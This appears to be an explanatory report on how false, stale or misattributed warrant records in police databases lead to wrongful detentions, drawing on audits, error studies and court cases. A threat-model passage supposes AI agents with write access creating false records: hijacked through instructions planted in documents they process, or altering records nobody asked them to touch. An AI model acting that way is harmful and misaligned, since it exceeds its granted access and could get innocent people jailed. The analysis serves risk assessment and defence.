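# How AI agents could cause wrongful detentions through police records and identification systems

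## How a police record leads to an arrest

Police officers in the United States routinely check the people they stop against computer records. They often hold someone because a record shows an outstanding warrant (a judge's order to arrest a named person) or a stolen car. The main national database of such records is the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), which the Federal Bureau of Investigation has run since 1967 and which nearly every US police force can search. If a record is false or belongs to someone else, an officer who relies on it may wrongly detain a person. Clerks and officers have long made such mistakes. A newer concern is AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction at each step. An agent connected to a police or court system could in principle create or alter records much faster than a clerk can, though the amount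 of harm would depend on what happens to a record after it is entered.

### From the courthouse to the database

Suppose a man on bail for a minor theft misses a court date. The judge, who has the case file, issues a warrant for his arrest, but almost nobody who handles the case afterwards will look at that file.

A clerk at the court, or at the sheriff's office or police department that will keep the warrant, types the man's details into a county or state system. This clerk has the warrant and can check the entry against it. The *Wanted Person File* chapter of the FBI's manual for NCIC users sets the conditions for a national entry. Only the agency that holds the warrant, electronically or on paper, may make the entry. It must also try to find out whether the state would extradite the man if he were found in another state. A code in the record shows the answer, and for a petty theft it may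 well limit the police to arresting him within the state. As an exception, an agency without the necessary equipment can have another agency or a regional dispatch centre hold the record for it under a written agreement, so the people responsible for the record may not be the people who keep the warrant.

The entry reaches the FBI through a state agency. *National Crime Information Systems*, from the Department of Justice, explains that the FBI provides a network connection to one agency in each state, which then gives local police their access. The state agency monitors how local forces use the system, but the man's record is one of a great many messages its staff handle. The FBI receives a set of fields (name, birth date, offence, warrant date and so on), not the warrant itself. Its computers reject entries with certain common errors, and its staff run quality checks.

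The system also compares new records with searches from the previous five days and notifies both agencies if it finds a match. A force that stopped the man on Monday may therefore learn on Thursday that another force wants him.

### What the FBI runs and what it does not

In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the FBI (2026) reported that the NCIC holds more than 19.5 million active records in 22 files and handles 10.8 million transactions a day, or about 125 a second. The files cover wanted and missing people, protection orders and immigration violators, but also guns, boats and number plates, so the total is not a count of people the police want to arrest. The number of transactions is not a count of traffic stops either. The FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records* (2026), the legal notice that describes the database, includes entries, updates and cancellations as transactions,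 as well as searches, and an officer may run several searches on one driver.

The NCIC database has grown considerably, while its daily use has fallen. It held 12 million records at the end of 2015 and averaged 12.6 million transactions a day that year, according to an archived FBI overview, *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)*. A December 2020 edition of the overview gave more than 17 million records. The daily average had fallen to 10 million by 2024, according to *Oversight of the Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Division* (Ferguson, 2024), testimony to Congress by the acting head of the FBI division that runs the system.

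The FBI hosts the records, but local, state and federal agencies enter most of them. Under the manual's opening chapter, *Introduction* (2026), each agency is responsible for the accuracy, timeliness and completeness of its own entries, and only the entering agency can change or cancel a record. The FBI does purge some kinds of record automatically after a set period, and it can step in when it detects a serious error, but wanted-person records have no expiry date. If the judge withdraws the man's warrant next week, the national record stays until the agency that entered it removes it. A police officer three counties away who hears about the withdrawal cannot delete the record.

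### At the roadside

Some months later, an officer stops the man for a broken tail light. The officer or a dispatcher searches his name and date of birth, and probably his number plate. A name search of the NCIC looks for records with exactly the same birth date and a surname that sounds like the one entered, so the results can include a stranger's warrant. A plate search can also bring up the man's record if the agency that entered it attached his car to it.

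Police call a response that matches a record on file a "hit". The officer who gets one sees quite a lot:

- the wanted person's name, aliases and physical description, down to scars and tattoos;
- the offence, the date of the warrant and a code for the court;
- any limit on extradition, and cautions such as "armed and dangerous";
- the name and telephone number of the entering agency.

The system returns a photograph only if the record has one and the officer asked for it. The officer does not see the warrant or the evidence behind it, and cannot tell from the screen if a judge withdrew the warrant the day before or a clerk typed the wrong birth date.

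Under the US Constitution, an arrest requires probable cause, which roughly means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. The FBI states, "An NCIC hit alone is not probable cause to arrest." The record ends with an instruction to confirm it immediately. In a step police call hit confirmation, the officer must contact the agency that entered the record to ask whether the warrant is still valid and matches the person stopped at the roadside.

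In the *Introduction*, the FBI tells officers that a confirmed hit may be the major or only element they need to detain or arrest someone. For a record about a person, this holds however long the record has been in the system. The FBI is more cautious about stolen property. Two years after a theft, the driver of a stolen car may well have bought it in good faith, so the FBI considers a hit of that age inadequate for an arrest without further facts. Hits from several other files, including those on gang members and people on supervised release, need no confirmation, but they come with warnings against arresting anyone on that information alone.

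The decision to arrest a wanted person therefore depends almost entirely on the confirmation, which the officer requests from the same agency that entered the record. The driver is not free to leave while the officer waits for a reply. The FBI's instructions call for confirmation when police are already detaining someone, and treat it as a check before arrest. A false record can therefore keep a person at the roadside, perhaps in handcuffs, even if the agency that entered it rejects it within minutes.

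### From the roadside to the cell

If the stop is outside the area where the agency that entered the record will pick the man up, the officer should not hold him on that record. If the stop is inside that area, then once the agency has confirmed the warrant, the officer arrests him and takes him to the local jail.

Jail staff book the arrested person by taking a photograph and fingerprints and recording the warrant as the reason for custody. The prints go to Next Generation Identification, the FBI's fingerprint and criminal history system, which by Ferguson's account holds 86 million criminal fingerprints. The FBI reports 99.99 per cent accuracy for searches on all ten fingers when human examiners work alongside the algorithm. This protects someone whom the police have confused with another person, provided that the other person's prints are on file. It does not help someone arrested on a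 warrant in their own name that is no longer valid, because the prints will correctly show that they are the person in the record.

The arresting force then adds a note to the NCIC record that it is holding him, and if the entering agency intends to collect him, NCIC retires the record five days later. The jailer sees a booking sheet, a confirmed warrant and perhaps a prisoner who says there has been a mistake, as guilty prisoners also do. The prisoner waits for the other county to collect him or for a hearing. The judge at that hearing may be the first person since the clerk to have both the court file and a reason to open it.

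### Wants without a warrant

Police can enter some wanted-person records without a judge's approval. An agency may enter a "temporary want" when an officer has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a sufficiently serious crime, the suspect may flee across a jurisdictional boundary, and circumstances prevent the agency from getting a warrant immediately. The agency must mark the entry as temporary and get a warrant as soon as possible. The NCIC automatically retires the record after 48 hours.

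Until 2026, temporary wants covered only felonies. The FBI extended them to violent misdemeanours in its notice of 13 May 2026. It said it had earlier opened the database to warrants for any misdemeanour without changing the corresponding rule for temporary wants, and that police had complained of a gap that could endanger lives. The July 2026 edition of the *Wanted Person File* defines violent misdemeanours as offences with the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. The force can be against people or property, so the category is wider than assault.

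A false temporary want disappears after two days, whereas a false warrant record can remain in the system for years, but two days is still long enough for someone to be stopped in traffic and jailed overnight. Confirmation is also less useful for a temporary want, because the entering agency has no warrant to check and can only vouch for what its own officer believed.

### Britain and the Schengen countries

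Other countries divide the work in a similar way. British police forces mark people as wanted on the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974. The Home Office supplies the system and has been replacing it with the Law Enforcement Data Service, while the forces are responsible for what they enter. In England and Wales, an officer who finds such a marker still needs a warrant or reasonable grounds to suspect an offence before making an arrest.

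The Schengen Information System, which EU countries share with a few neighbours, gives the record more legal force. A country enters an alert for arrest based on a European Arrest Warrant, and the alert and its attached data have the same legal effect as the warrant. Only the country that entered the alert may change or delete it, much as with the NCIC. But an alert for arrest expires after at most five years unless that country extends it, whereas an American warrant record does not expire.

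### Where an AI agent comes in

The FBI distinguishes direct access to the NCIC, which is authority to search or update it without another agency's help, from indirect access, which allows neither. For judging AI agents, the distinction between reading and writing records is more useful. An agent that only summarises hits for an officer can mislead that officer, but it doesn't change the database. An agent with write access, meaning permission to create, change or delete records, can leave a false record for every officer who later searches the name. The agent doesn't need write access to the NCIC itself, because a false entry in a court's or sheriff's system could reach the national database by the same route as the missed court date.

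A threat model describes who or what might cause a harm, with what access, by what means and against which defences. Here it has to cover an official who misuses an agent to enter something false, an outsider who hijacks one (for instance, by planting instructions in a document it processes), errors such as attaching a warrant to the wrong John Smith, and misconduct by an agent that alters records nobody asked it to touch. The resulting record may be fabricated (the warrant or theft never existed), misattributed (a real warrant is under the wrong person's name) or stale (it was once correct but is overdue for cancellation). Intruders are a concern for the NCIC with or without AI. *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), an Associated Press story of 21 November carried by ABC News, reported that the FBI was looking into an apparent breach whose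 scope was not yet clear.

The argument that AI agents could cause wrongful detentions in large numbers needs four claims to be true together:

- Police detain people because of records, often before anyone looks at the paper behind them.
- Records can be false.
- AI agents may make records false, whether by misuse, hijacking, error or misconduct.
- The controls that ought to catch a false record may catch it only after the police have held someone.

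The rules for handling a hit partly support the claim about detention, at least for the minutes at the roadside. The other three claims need a different kind of evidence. Even if all four are true, the number of wrongful detentions could be small, because a false record has no effect until an officer searches for that person, and a confirmation request gives someone at the entering agency a chance to discover that there is no warrant. How much these two facts reduce the total depends on how often confirmation fails and on the time to detection, which is the interval between a false record's entry and its discovery.

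## How often warrant and criminal records are wrong

Clerks, courts and police forces were producing false records long before AI agents existed. Since the 1970s, auditors and researchers have measured on and off how often the records are wrong. The error rates they found range from zero to 90 per cent, largely because they counted different things.

### Stale, misattributed and fabricated records

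The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, checked a sample of NCIC warrants for its report *An Assessment of Alternatives for a National Computerized Criminal History System* (1982). In one extreme case, a warrant was still in the file in August 1979, although the local authorities had closed it on 9 December 1971.

The Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes a woman it calls Alice, whose sister gave Alice's name when she was arrested in California. The sheriff told Alice that he had fixed the problem, but years later the sister's conviction was still under Alice's name.

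The mistake can also happen before anyone enters a record. The Los Angeles Times' *A woman was wrongfully arrested and jailed as a fraud suspect* (2016) describes how California insurance investigators interviewed and photographed a suspect who called herself Maria Mercedes Hernandez and gave a false date of birth. They then confused her with Maria Elena Hernandez, a 62-year-old retired cleaner who lived seven miles away and could not drive. Officers arrested Maria Elena at home before sunrise, and she spent nearly two days in jail. A clerk comparing the database entry with the warrant would not have caught the error, because the warrant itself named the wrong woman.

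The error studies contain very little about fabricated records. The closest example is in *Criminal Justice "Hot" Files* (Woodard, 1986), a survey of wanted-person and stolen-property databases for the Department of Justice. It describes a rule that an agency must cancel a stolen-vehicle entry if it learns that the theft report was "false or fictitious". In such cases, a member of the public has lied and the clerk has entered the lie in good faith, so an auditor who compares the entry with the theft report will find no error.

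Nearly all published measurements cover stale records and clerical errors, so they are a poor guide to how many invented records exist or how easily anyone would notice one that an AI agent had written.

### Three different error rates

An error rate of 5 per cent could mean that 5 per cent of the records in a file are wrong, 5 per cent of the hits officers receive are wrong, or 5 per cent of the people they arrest are the wrong people. These three rates can differ greatly within a single police force.

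Take an imaginary county with 10,000 warrants on file, of which 500 are stale. Its record error rate is 5 per cent. Over a year its officers get 1,000 hits:

- 700 are on the right person, with a valid warrant;
- 100 are on stale warrants;
- 200 are on valid warrants for somebody else with a similar name and the same birth date.

Stale warrants make up a larger share of the hits than of the file. This is plausible because people who have already settled their cases have no reason to avoid the police, while some people who are still wanted have moved away or are hiding. The 200 name matches involve no error in the database, but 300 of the 1,000 hits (30 per cent) are still wrong.

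Suppose that confirmation clears 290 of those 300 people. Police arrest the other ten, six on stale warrants and four because they have the wrong person. Together with the 700 valid arrests, that makes 710, of which about 0.6 per cent are of the wrong person and 1.4 per cent are mistaken for either reason.

The county could truthfully publish an error rate of 5 per cent, 30 per cent or 0.6 per cent. The 30 per cent figure matters more for wrongful detention than its critics might allow, because all 300 people had to wait at the roadside while somebody checked. The arrest figure depends on the clerk who answers the officer's request checking the court file. If the clerk looks at the computer entry instead, the stale warrants will seem valid. If all 100 lead to arrests, the share of mistaken arrests rises from 1.4 to about 13 per cent, even with no change to the records.

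### Errors in warrant files

The 1971 warrant turned up in the best early measurement of the national warrant file's accuracy. On 4 August 1979, OTA drew a random sample of 405 from the 127,500 general warrants in the NCIC. Its researchers telephoned or wrote to the agencies that had entered them and got answers on 394. Local authorities had already cleared or withdrawn 23 of these, or 5.8 per cent, with a margin of error of four percentage points. At that rate, the whole file would contain about 7,400 such warrants.

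Twelve of the 23 had ended more than a month before the sample, seven of them more than six months before. Many of the others were only slightly out of date. Five had ended three days before the sample, which looks like ordinary paperwork delay.

The 5.8 per cent is also a cautious count. It excludes 20 warrants that agencies said had ended but could not give a date for, 16 that they had no record of, and three that they could not find, although they still wanted the person. Including these gives 62 doubtful warrants out of 394, or about 16 per cent. That is surely too high, since some of the 20 may have ended after the sample date, and the FBI thought agencies might have found some of the missing 16 by searching on the case number. Any fabricated warrants in the sample would have been among those 16, but lost or misfiled paperwork is a much more likely explanation.

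The FBI began auditing the states' entries in 1984. Its auditors sampled entries from at least a dozen local agencies in each state and compared them with police and court files. Woodard gives the results for wanted-person records in six states. An entry is invalid if its warrant is no longer in force, for instance because police have served it, and inaccurate if it contains wrong details.

| State | Entries checked | Invalid | Inaccurate | Share wrong |
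|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 346 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| New Jersey | 842 | 16 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Arizona | 376 | 5 | 5 | 2.7% |
| Oregon | 413 | 3 | 11 | 3.4% |
| South Carolina | 341 | 18 | 10 | 8.2% |
| Alabama | 333 | 44 | 29 | 21.9% |

Even the Alabama figure may be too low. Agencies there had cleared another 67 records from the original sample just before the audit, apparently because they knew it was coming. If all 67 were wrong, the true error rate was 35 per cent.

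The auditors also looked at 453 entries from the police department in Mobile, Alabama, and found that 338 gave the wanted person's height as 7 feet 11 inches and weight as 499 pounds, the largest values the system accepts. Some gave the date of birth as "01/01/01". Someone had evidently filled in the required fields with made-up values. Not every wrong record adds to the risk of wrongful detention. Because a name search depends on the birth date, an invented one is more likely to make police miss a wanted person than arrest an innocent one.

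Some stolen-car records are wrong because owners find their cars and forget to tell the police. They are then driving a car that the database still lists as stolen. Auditors found this error in 30 of the 828 vehicle entries they checked in South Carolina. In Alabama, 100 of 707 vehicle entries had no case file to support them.

Woodard warned against judging the whole database by a few audits. The table supports this warning, because Wisconsin and Alabama differ so much that a national average would not describe either state.

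One national figure still became well known. In 1985 *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a Los Angeles Times editorial about the FBI's audits, stated that the NCIC was sending out 12,000 false or inaccurate reports on suspects every day. It also gave an error ratio of 2.4 per cent and a volume of nearly 500,000 inquiries a day. The editorial does not explain where the 12,000 came from, but 2.4 per cent of 500,000 is 12,000, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

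If somebody did multiply the two numbers, the result is wrong because it assumes that every inquiry produced a report on a suspect. An officer who searches an ordinary driver's name usually gets nothing back. The editorial credits the system with capturing more than 70,000 wanted felons a year, or about 190 a day. Some faulty reports would have concerned lesser matters, but 12,000 a day would still be more than 60 for every felon caught. The 2.4 per cent figure is more useful, though the editorial doesn't make clear whether it was a share of records or of responses.

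All these audits cover the NCIC, which holds only a minority of American warrants. At the end of 2014, the states' own databases held 7.8 million active warrants, while the NCIC held 2.1 million wanted-person records (DeBacco and Schauffler, 2017, *State Progress in Record Reporting for Firearm-Related Background Checks*). One reason for the gap is that the NCIC requires agencies to validate their entries periodically and answer confirmation requests at any hour. Some courts and police forces find this too much work and enter warrants only in a state or local system, which often doesn't require periodic validation. The best-known error studies therefore largely exclude the warrants that nobody has to review, which are probably no more accurate than the rest.

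### The 42 per cent figure for immigration hits

The highest error rates come from a think tank's study of hits in the NCIC. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government added thousands of civil immigration records to the database, so that a police officer who stopped a driver could learn if immigration authorities wanted that person. The officer would contact the Department of Homeland Security to check any hit.

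The Migration Policy Institute's *MPI Report Shows Database Errors Plague Federal Effort to Induce Immigration Enforcement* (2005) uses data that the department released to settle part of a lawsuit. Between 2002 and 2004, the department could not confirm 42 per cent of the immigration hits, almost 9,000 cases, which implies a total of a little over 21,000. The 42 per cent covers only this small and unusually troublesome category of record, though it is easily misquoted as the error rate of the NCIC or even of all police queries.

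Some of these hits may not have been false. When the department could not confirm that someone had violated immigration law, the record could have been out of date, the driver could have had a similar name to someone else, or officials could have been unable to settle the question from their own files. The Migration Policy Institute treats all of these hits as false positives and thinks they probably caused wrongful detentions, but it does not say how many people were detained.

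Officers in California and Maine searched the same national database, but 18 per cent of hits were unconfirmed in California and 90 per cent in Maine. This is probably because police in Maine stopped far fewer people whom the immigration authorities wanted, so chance matches made up most of their hits. If so, the error rate for hits depends heavily on whom the police search for, and nobody could predict it by auditing the records alone.

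### Arrests without outcomes

Criminal histories, often called rap sheets, list a person's arrests and their outcomes. A rap sheet is not an order to arrest anyone, but judges consult it when they set bail, so an acquittal missing from the file can lengthen a detention that began for another reason.

OTA also took 400 arrests from rap sheets that the FBI's fingerprint division had recently sent out and 400 from those that the NCIC had sent out, then asked local prosecutors what had happened. From their answers, it could verify only 168 of the fingerprint-division arrests and 165 of the NCIC arrests. Of these, 27 to 30 per cent lacked a court outcome that was at least four months old, and about a fifth had the wrong charge, outcome or sentence. Only 43 of the 168 fingerprint-division records and 74 of the 165 NCIC records were complete, accurate and unambiguous.

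The margin of error was six percentage points, and the sample represents only records in use. OTA also thought it had undercounted missing outcomes, because in many of the cases it had to drop, the police had released the person before any court appearance, and some of those rap sheets still showed an arrest with no outcome. The FBI blamed many of the discrepancies on charges changing between arrest, prosecution and plea bargain. That reasonably explains wrong charges, but not missing acquittals.

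Kenneth Laudon, who had been a contractor on the OTA project, examined the quality of data in the American criminal-record system in *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems* (1986). Because he worked on the OTA project, the article should not count as independent confirmation of it.

Many arrest records lack an outcome, and the problem seems to have improved little since the 1980s. OTA found that states had outcomes for an average of 66 per cent of arrests in 1982. A letter published by the Texas Attorney General's Office (2018) gives an average of 68 per cent for all arrests in state files nationwide, though the two averages are not strictly comparable.

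States reported some progress between 2006 and 2012. *Criminal History Records* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew on states' own reports. Twenty states had outcomes for more than 75 per cent of their arrests in 2012, up from 16 in 2006, while ten had outcomes for half or fewer. These self-reported figures may be inaccurate. In a more direct test, the Washington State Auditor's Office (2015) matched court outcomes from 2012 against the state's criminal history database and found 33 per cent missing, though only 11 per cent of the missing outcomes concerned felonies.

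FBI officials told GAO that people had misunderstood the often-repeated claim that only half of the arrests in the national index had outcomes. Some states keep the outcomes in their own databases, and the FBI retrieves them when someone requests the record. The officials added that no state could have outcomes for 100 per cent of its arrests, because a felony case can take more than a year. These are reasonable grounds for not counting every missing outcome as an error. A missing outcome also does not mean that the record is attached to the wrong person. The National Center for State Courts considers criminal histories highly accurate because states tie them to fingerprints.

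*Which Is Scarier* (Vaas, 2005) reported that a review for an association of background-screening companies found a combined rate of 11.7 per cent for missed records and false positives in the FBI's criminal databases. This figure needs careful handling because the association's members sell an alternative to the FBI's checks, and because it includes missed records, which do not get innocent people arrested.

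The other figure comes from Massachusetts, where Theodore Cross and two colleagues compared 480 cases in an FBI database with local police files. *Study examines accuracy of arrest data in FBI's NIBRS crime database* (Forrest, 2022) reports that about 16 per cent were wrong about whether police had made an arrest or issued a summons. Most errors were omissions, and for sexual assaults the database omitted an arrest or summons in nearly 41 per cent of cases. This database is used for crime statistics, and officers do not search it for warrants at the roadside. The study is relevant mainly because the errors arose from much the same neglect as stale warrants do. Many arrests took place a day or more after the crime, when the clerk had already completed the entry, and nobody went back to update it.

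### People jailed by mistake

Counts of wrongful jailings avoid the need to estimate how many record errors lead to detention, but they are incomplete. The fullest comes from Los Angeles County. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County using cameras to combat wrongful jailings* (2012) cites the newspaper's earlier finding that authorities there had jailed people mistaken for wanted criminals more than 1,480 times in five years, or nearly 300 times a year. Many of those jailed shared a name with a wanted person, and others had their identities stolen by one. The total counts jailings rather than people, so some people may appear in it twice. One mechanic, whom the county had held for nine days in 1989, spent more than a month in jail on the same warrant 20 years later.

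After the newspaper published its investigation in December 2011, the sheriff's department began photographing people cited without showing identification and requiring a side-by-side comparison of each prisoner with the person on the warrant. It reported 120 wrongful jailings in the first eight months of 2012, compared with 124 in the same months of 2011. Both figures imply fewer than 190 a year, so much of the decline came before the reforms.

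The number of people jailed by mistake later fell more steeply. The Los Angeles Times found that the county released at least six people from May to July 2016 after discovering that they were not the suspects, a pace of about two dozen a year. The real number was higher, because the six do not include anyone who got out on bail before the authorities recognised the mistake, as Maria Elena Hernandez did.

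A lawsuit in San Bernardino County, next to Los Angeles, alleged up to 450 wrongful arrests on other people's warrants in five years, according to the ABA Journal's *Up to 450 mistakenly jailed on warrants for others in one California*. The plaintiff, Manuel Bravo Martinez, was jailed after a traffic stop in 2015 because he had the same name as a wanted man, although their birth dates differed and the other man's fingerprints were on file. In Denver, civil rights lawyers alleged more than 500 wrongful jailings in seven years, including that of a black man who spent nine days in jail on a warrant for a white man.

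These numbers probably miss many cases. The Los Angeles count includes a jailing only if an official accepts that it was a mistake, and deputies investigated few of the complaints from prisoners whom courts later found to be the wrong people. Before anyone noticed the mistake, some of the people in the Denver suit allegedly pleaded guilty to crimes they had not committed. The counts also leave out drivers whom police released at the roadside. They cover only mistaken identity, so they would not include a person held on a withdrawn warrant in their own name.

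These cases do not yield an arrest error rate either, because the newspaper's reports do not give the number of people arrested on warrants. Sheriff's officials in Los Angeles correctly called the cases a tiny fraction of the jail population, but the proper comparison is with warrant arrests.

### The accuracy exemption and the lack of a current rate

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to the people they make decisions about. The Department of Justice exempted the NCIC from this duty in March 2003. The FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2003) gives three main reasons. The first is that nobody can know in advance which information will prove accurate or relevant, since a seemingly trivial detail may matter later. The second is that a strict duty would limit the judgement of investigators and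 analysts. The third is that the vast majority of the records come from other agencies, so the FBI cannot ensure compliance.

The argument that details can gain significance makes sense for an investigator's notes but much less for a warrant, because a court either has or has not withdrawn it. The point about other agencies is stronger, because the FBI does not hold the court files. A coalition letter opposing the change, which the ACLU published, called it a sharp departure from a thirty-year understanding that the FBI could run the database if it complied with the Act.

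The NCIC's own accuracy rules still apply despite the exemption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected to the exemptions in 2019. In response, the FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2020) cites the rules on validation, confirmation and regular audits, and argues that the steps an agency takes to promote accuracy matter more than whether some of its records are wrong. It gives no error rate to show how well those steps work.

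The warrant studies from 1979 and the mid-1980s predate most of the records in today's file and much of the technology that police use to enter and search them, so neither 5.8 per cent nor 2.4 per cent can be used as a present-day rate. A current national rate may not exist. The FBI audits every state's system, and a sample of local agencies, once every three years, so it may well have the results needed to calculate one.

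## How an error spreads between databases and survives correction

The same mistake may be in a court's computer, a county warrant system, a state system and the NCIC, but an audit of one database counts it only once. Correcting one copy does not necessarily correct the others, so a man can convince a judge that the police have the wrong person, be released, and be arrested again on the same warrant a few years later.

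### Entries travel further than cancellations

When a judge issues a warrant, the agency that will serve it has a good reason to enter it promptly, because officers cannot find a warrant that is not in the system. If the judge later withdraws it, somebody has to remove the entry from every system that holds it, but the agency no longer has that reason to act promptly, because no officer is waiting for the result.

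The best-known example comes from Dale County, Alabama. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. United States* (2009), the court there recalled a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring in February 2004, apparently because it had issued the warrant in error. The court clerk's office and the sheriff's department were in the same building, but their databases were not electronically linked. Someone from the department returned the paper warrant to the clerk but did not update the computer entry. The department had no routine for checking its entries, so the warrant stayed active on its computer for five months.

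That July, Herring went to the sheriff's department in neighbouring Coffee County to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator, Mark Anderson, asked the department's warrant clerk to check for warrants. She found none, so she phoned her counterpart in Dale County, who checked her computer and reported an active one. Anderson followed Herring, pulled him over and arrested him, and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in the truck. Meanwhile, the Dale County clerk looked for the paper warrant to fax it over, could not find it, and called the court, where she learned that the warrant had been recalled. All this took 10 to 15 minutes, but Anderson had already made the arrest.

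Coffee County's own database was correct throughout. This did not protect Herring, because an officer could also check with a neighbouring county, which passed on the error by telephone.

Judge Morgan Christen (2014), in *Gant v. County of Los Angeles*, describes two warrant databases in California. Any police force in the state can search the Wanted Persons System, and any force in Los Angeles County can also search a separate County Warrant System for the county's courts. Both follow the NCIC's rule that only the agency responsible for an entry can update it, so officers from any other agency who discover they have arrested the wrong person cannot correct the record that led to the arrest.

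### The odds of correcting every copy

Suppose a withdrawn warrant is in *n* databases, and staff correct each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that they correct every copy is *pⁿ*. If there are five copies and *p* is 95 per cent, this is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The other 23 per cent or so of withdrawn warrants would remain active in at least one database.

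| Chance of correcting each copy | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

An auditor who checks only one database would underestimate how many people the errors affect. If judges withdraw 1,000 warrants with five copies each, about 250 of the 5,000 copies stay wrong, and an auditor would find an error rate of 5 per cent in any one database. But those 250 copies affect about 226 different people, or 23 per cent of those with withdrawn warrants.

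The 95 per cent is only an illustration, and real agencies may do much better. Both clerks in the Herring case testified that they could remember no similar mix-up. (The Dale County clerk had said at an earlier hearing that there had been problems "several times", then corrected herself.)

The assumption that each database is corrected independently is also doubtful. If one cancellation automatically updates all five databases, 95 per cent of withdrawn warrants are removed from all of them and the other 5 per cent stay in all of them. Fewer people are at risk, but officers who check one of the remaining warrants by comparing databases will find the same false record in each.

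Many warrants pass from court to sheriff to state to the NCIC, and a cancellation may have to follow the same path. If each of five steps works 95 per cent of the time, and a failure at one step leaves all the later copies wrong, the chance that every copy is corrected is 77 per cent. The chance would be the same if the five copies were corrected independently, but the last copy would then be wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of 23 per cent, and the average number of wrong copies per warrant would be 0.25 instead of 0.70. The last copy is likely to be the one that the most police officers can search.

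### A software change in Alameda County

Errors in different people's cases can share a cause, just as errors in copies of the same record can. On 1 August 2016, Alameda County in California replaced a court records system from the 1970s with Tyler Technologies' Odyssey Case Manager. Police rely on such court data when deciding whom to arrest or release, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

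Court staff found the new system slow to use. A union representative said a task that had needed two mouse clicks could now take 25, according to the ABA Journal. The public defender's office reported a backlog of 12,000 files that was growing by up to 300 a day. Thousands of unrelated people had become less likely to get a prompt correction, all at the same time.

KQED's *Alameda County Public Defender* reported that the public defender's first motion listed 26 affected cases, including false arrests over matters the courts had already settled. According to KQED, the list later grew to 51, and the office filed identical motions in more than 2,000 cases asking the court to fix the problem. The 51 cases also include people who were jailed past their release dates, kept on probation too long or wrongly listed for sex-offender registration, and the 2,000 motions cover clients the office thought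 were at risk, so neither number is a count of wrongful arrests. In its *Petition for Writ of Mandate*, the office asked a state appeal court to recognise a constitutional right not to be arrested on a recalled warrant.

Tyler Technologies replied that Alameda was not representative of its projects, KQED reported. The company had some grounds for saying this, since 26 court systems in California used the software. But campaigners in Shelby County, Tennessee, filed a lawsuit with similar allegations. The way each county introduced the software may have been more to blame than the software itself. An AI agent that handled cancellations for a whole court could fail in the same way, and one fault could affect every file it processed.

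### One man's details on another man's warrant

Reginald Lenard Smith's experience suggests that a correction may not be permanent, contrary to another assumption of the copying model. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California set out his account in a March 2015 order, *Reginald Smith v. County of Los Angeles*. The court had to assume much of his account was true at that stage of the lawsuit.

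In 1991 Robert Lee Cooks, under the name Reggie Lamar Smith, failed to appear for sentencing for sexual battery. The warrant for Cooks carried the birth date of another man, Reginald Smith. A second order from the same U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, issued in May 2015, describes how this allegedly happened. The victim had given the name "Reggie Smith" to an investigator, Barbara Fryer. Fryer searched police databases for that name, found Reginald Smith, and listed his birth date, driving licence number and state fingerprint number as Cooks's in her report.

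Smith's lawyer told Courthouse News that police arrested Cooks on other charges in Georgia and sent him to California, where warrant checks missed this warrant because it had Smith's details. Smith alleges that the sheriff's department learned of one such failure in 1995 and jailed yet another Reginald Smith on the warrant in 1997.

The Reginald Smith who later sued was stopped by Tennessee police for a minor traffic violation in July 2007 and arrested on the warrant. He was held in Tennessee and California until 28 August, just over a month. Part of that detention was lawful, because California also had a misdemeanour warrant that was for him. A district attorney's investigator then established that Cooks had been in federal prison all along.

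On the day of Smith's release, the court reissued the warrant. The sheriff's department allegedly created a new record that again listed Smith's name and birth date, without noting that he had been cleared or that Cooks was in prison. In 2010 it allegedly added his Social Security number, driving licence number and biometric identifiers. A fingerprint check that should have cleared him could now have matched him to the record instead. Los Angeles police arrested him on the warrant in 2011. He also says that the State Department refused him a passport because of the warrant. The sheriff's department later removed the unique identifiers but left his name and birth date.

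Fryer's lawyers argued that somebody had corrected the record in 1995 by adding Cooks's name, prison number and fingerprint numbers. Smith replied that these details were in a remarks section, but officers search by field. The judge pointed out that nobody seemed to have removed the wrong details. Unless someone removes the wrong name from a record, an officer who searches for it can still get a hit, even after the right name is added.

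### A clearance that stays on paper

People who prove that a warrant is for someone else can get a "judicial clearance form" from a California court. Los Angeles County also had a policy of adding an "exoneration" entry to its warrant system, according to Boggs's summary of *Rivera v. County of Los Angeles*. If nobody makes that entry, the correction exists only on the form the person carries.

Kelvin Gant has a non-identical twin, Kevin. By April 2008, police had arrested Kelvin on his brother's warrants at least four times and perhaps six. That month, officers in Torrance questioned him about an attempt to get a refund on a cinema ticket. They arrested him even though he showed them his clearance form. Christen records that Kelvin's fingerprints came back that evening with a different state number from the one on the warrant, which proved that he was not Kevin. The police did not notice,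 and he spent the night in jail.

The fingerprint report also listed "Kevin Thomas Gant" as one of Kelvin's aliases. The alias may have come from one of the earlier mistaken arrests. If so, the police's own error had created what looked like evidence that the brothers were one person.

Gant argued that Los Angeles had violated his rights by not entering his clearance in the county system. The appeal court disagreed, because the warrant correctly described Kevin and included his fingerprint number, which the arresting force could have compared with Kelvin's. It did not decide whether the result would be different for a warrant without such a number. The court's reasoning about whether the warrant was specific enough is sound, but the fingerprint number became useful only after police had arrested Gant and taken his prints. An entry showing that he had been cleared might have stopped them earlier.

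A person who relies on a paper clearance form also has to keep it. *Santiago Rivera v. County of Los Angeles* (O'Scannlain, 2014) describes a man who is apparently the mechanic whom Los Angeles County jailed in 1989 and again 20 years later on a 1985 warrant for someone with the same name. At his second arrest, he could not produce his clearance form.

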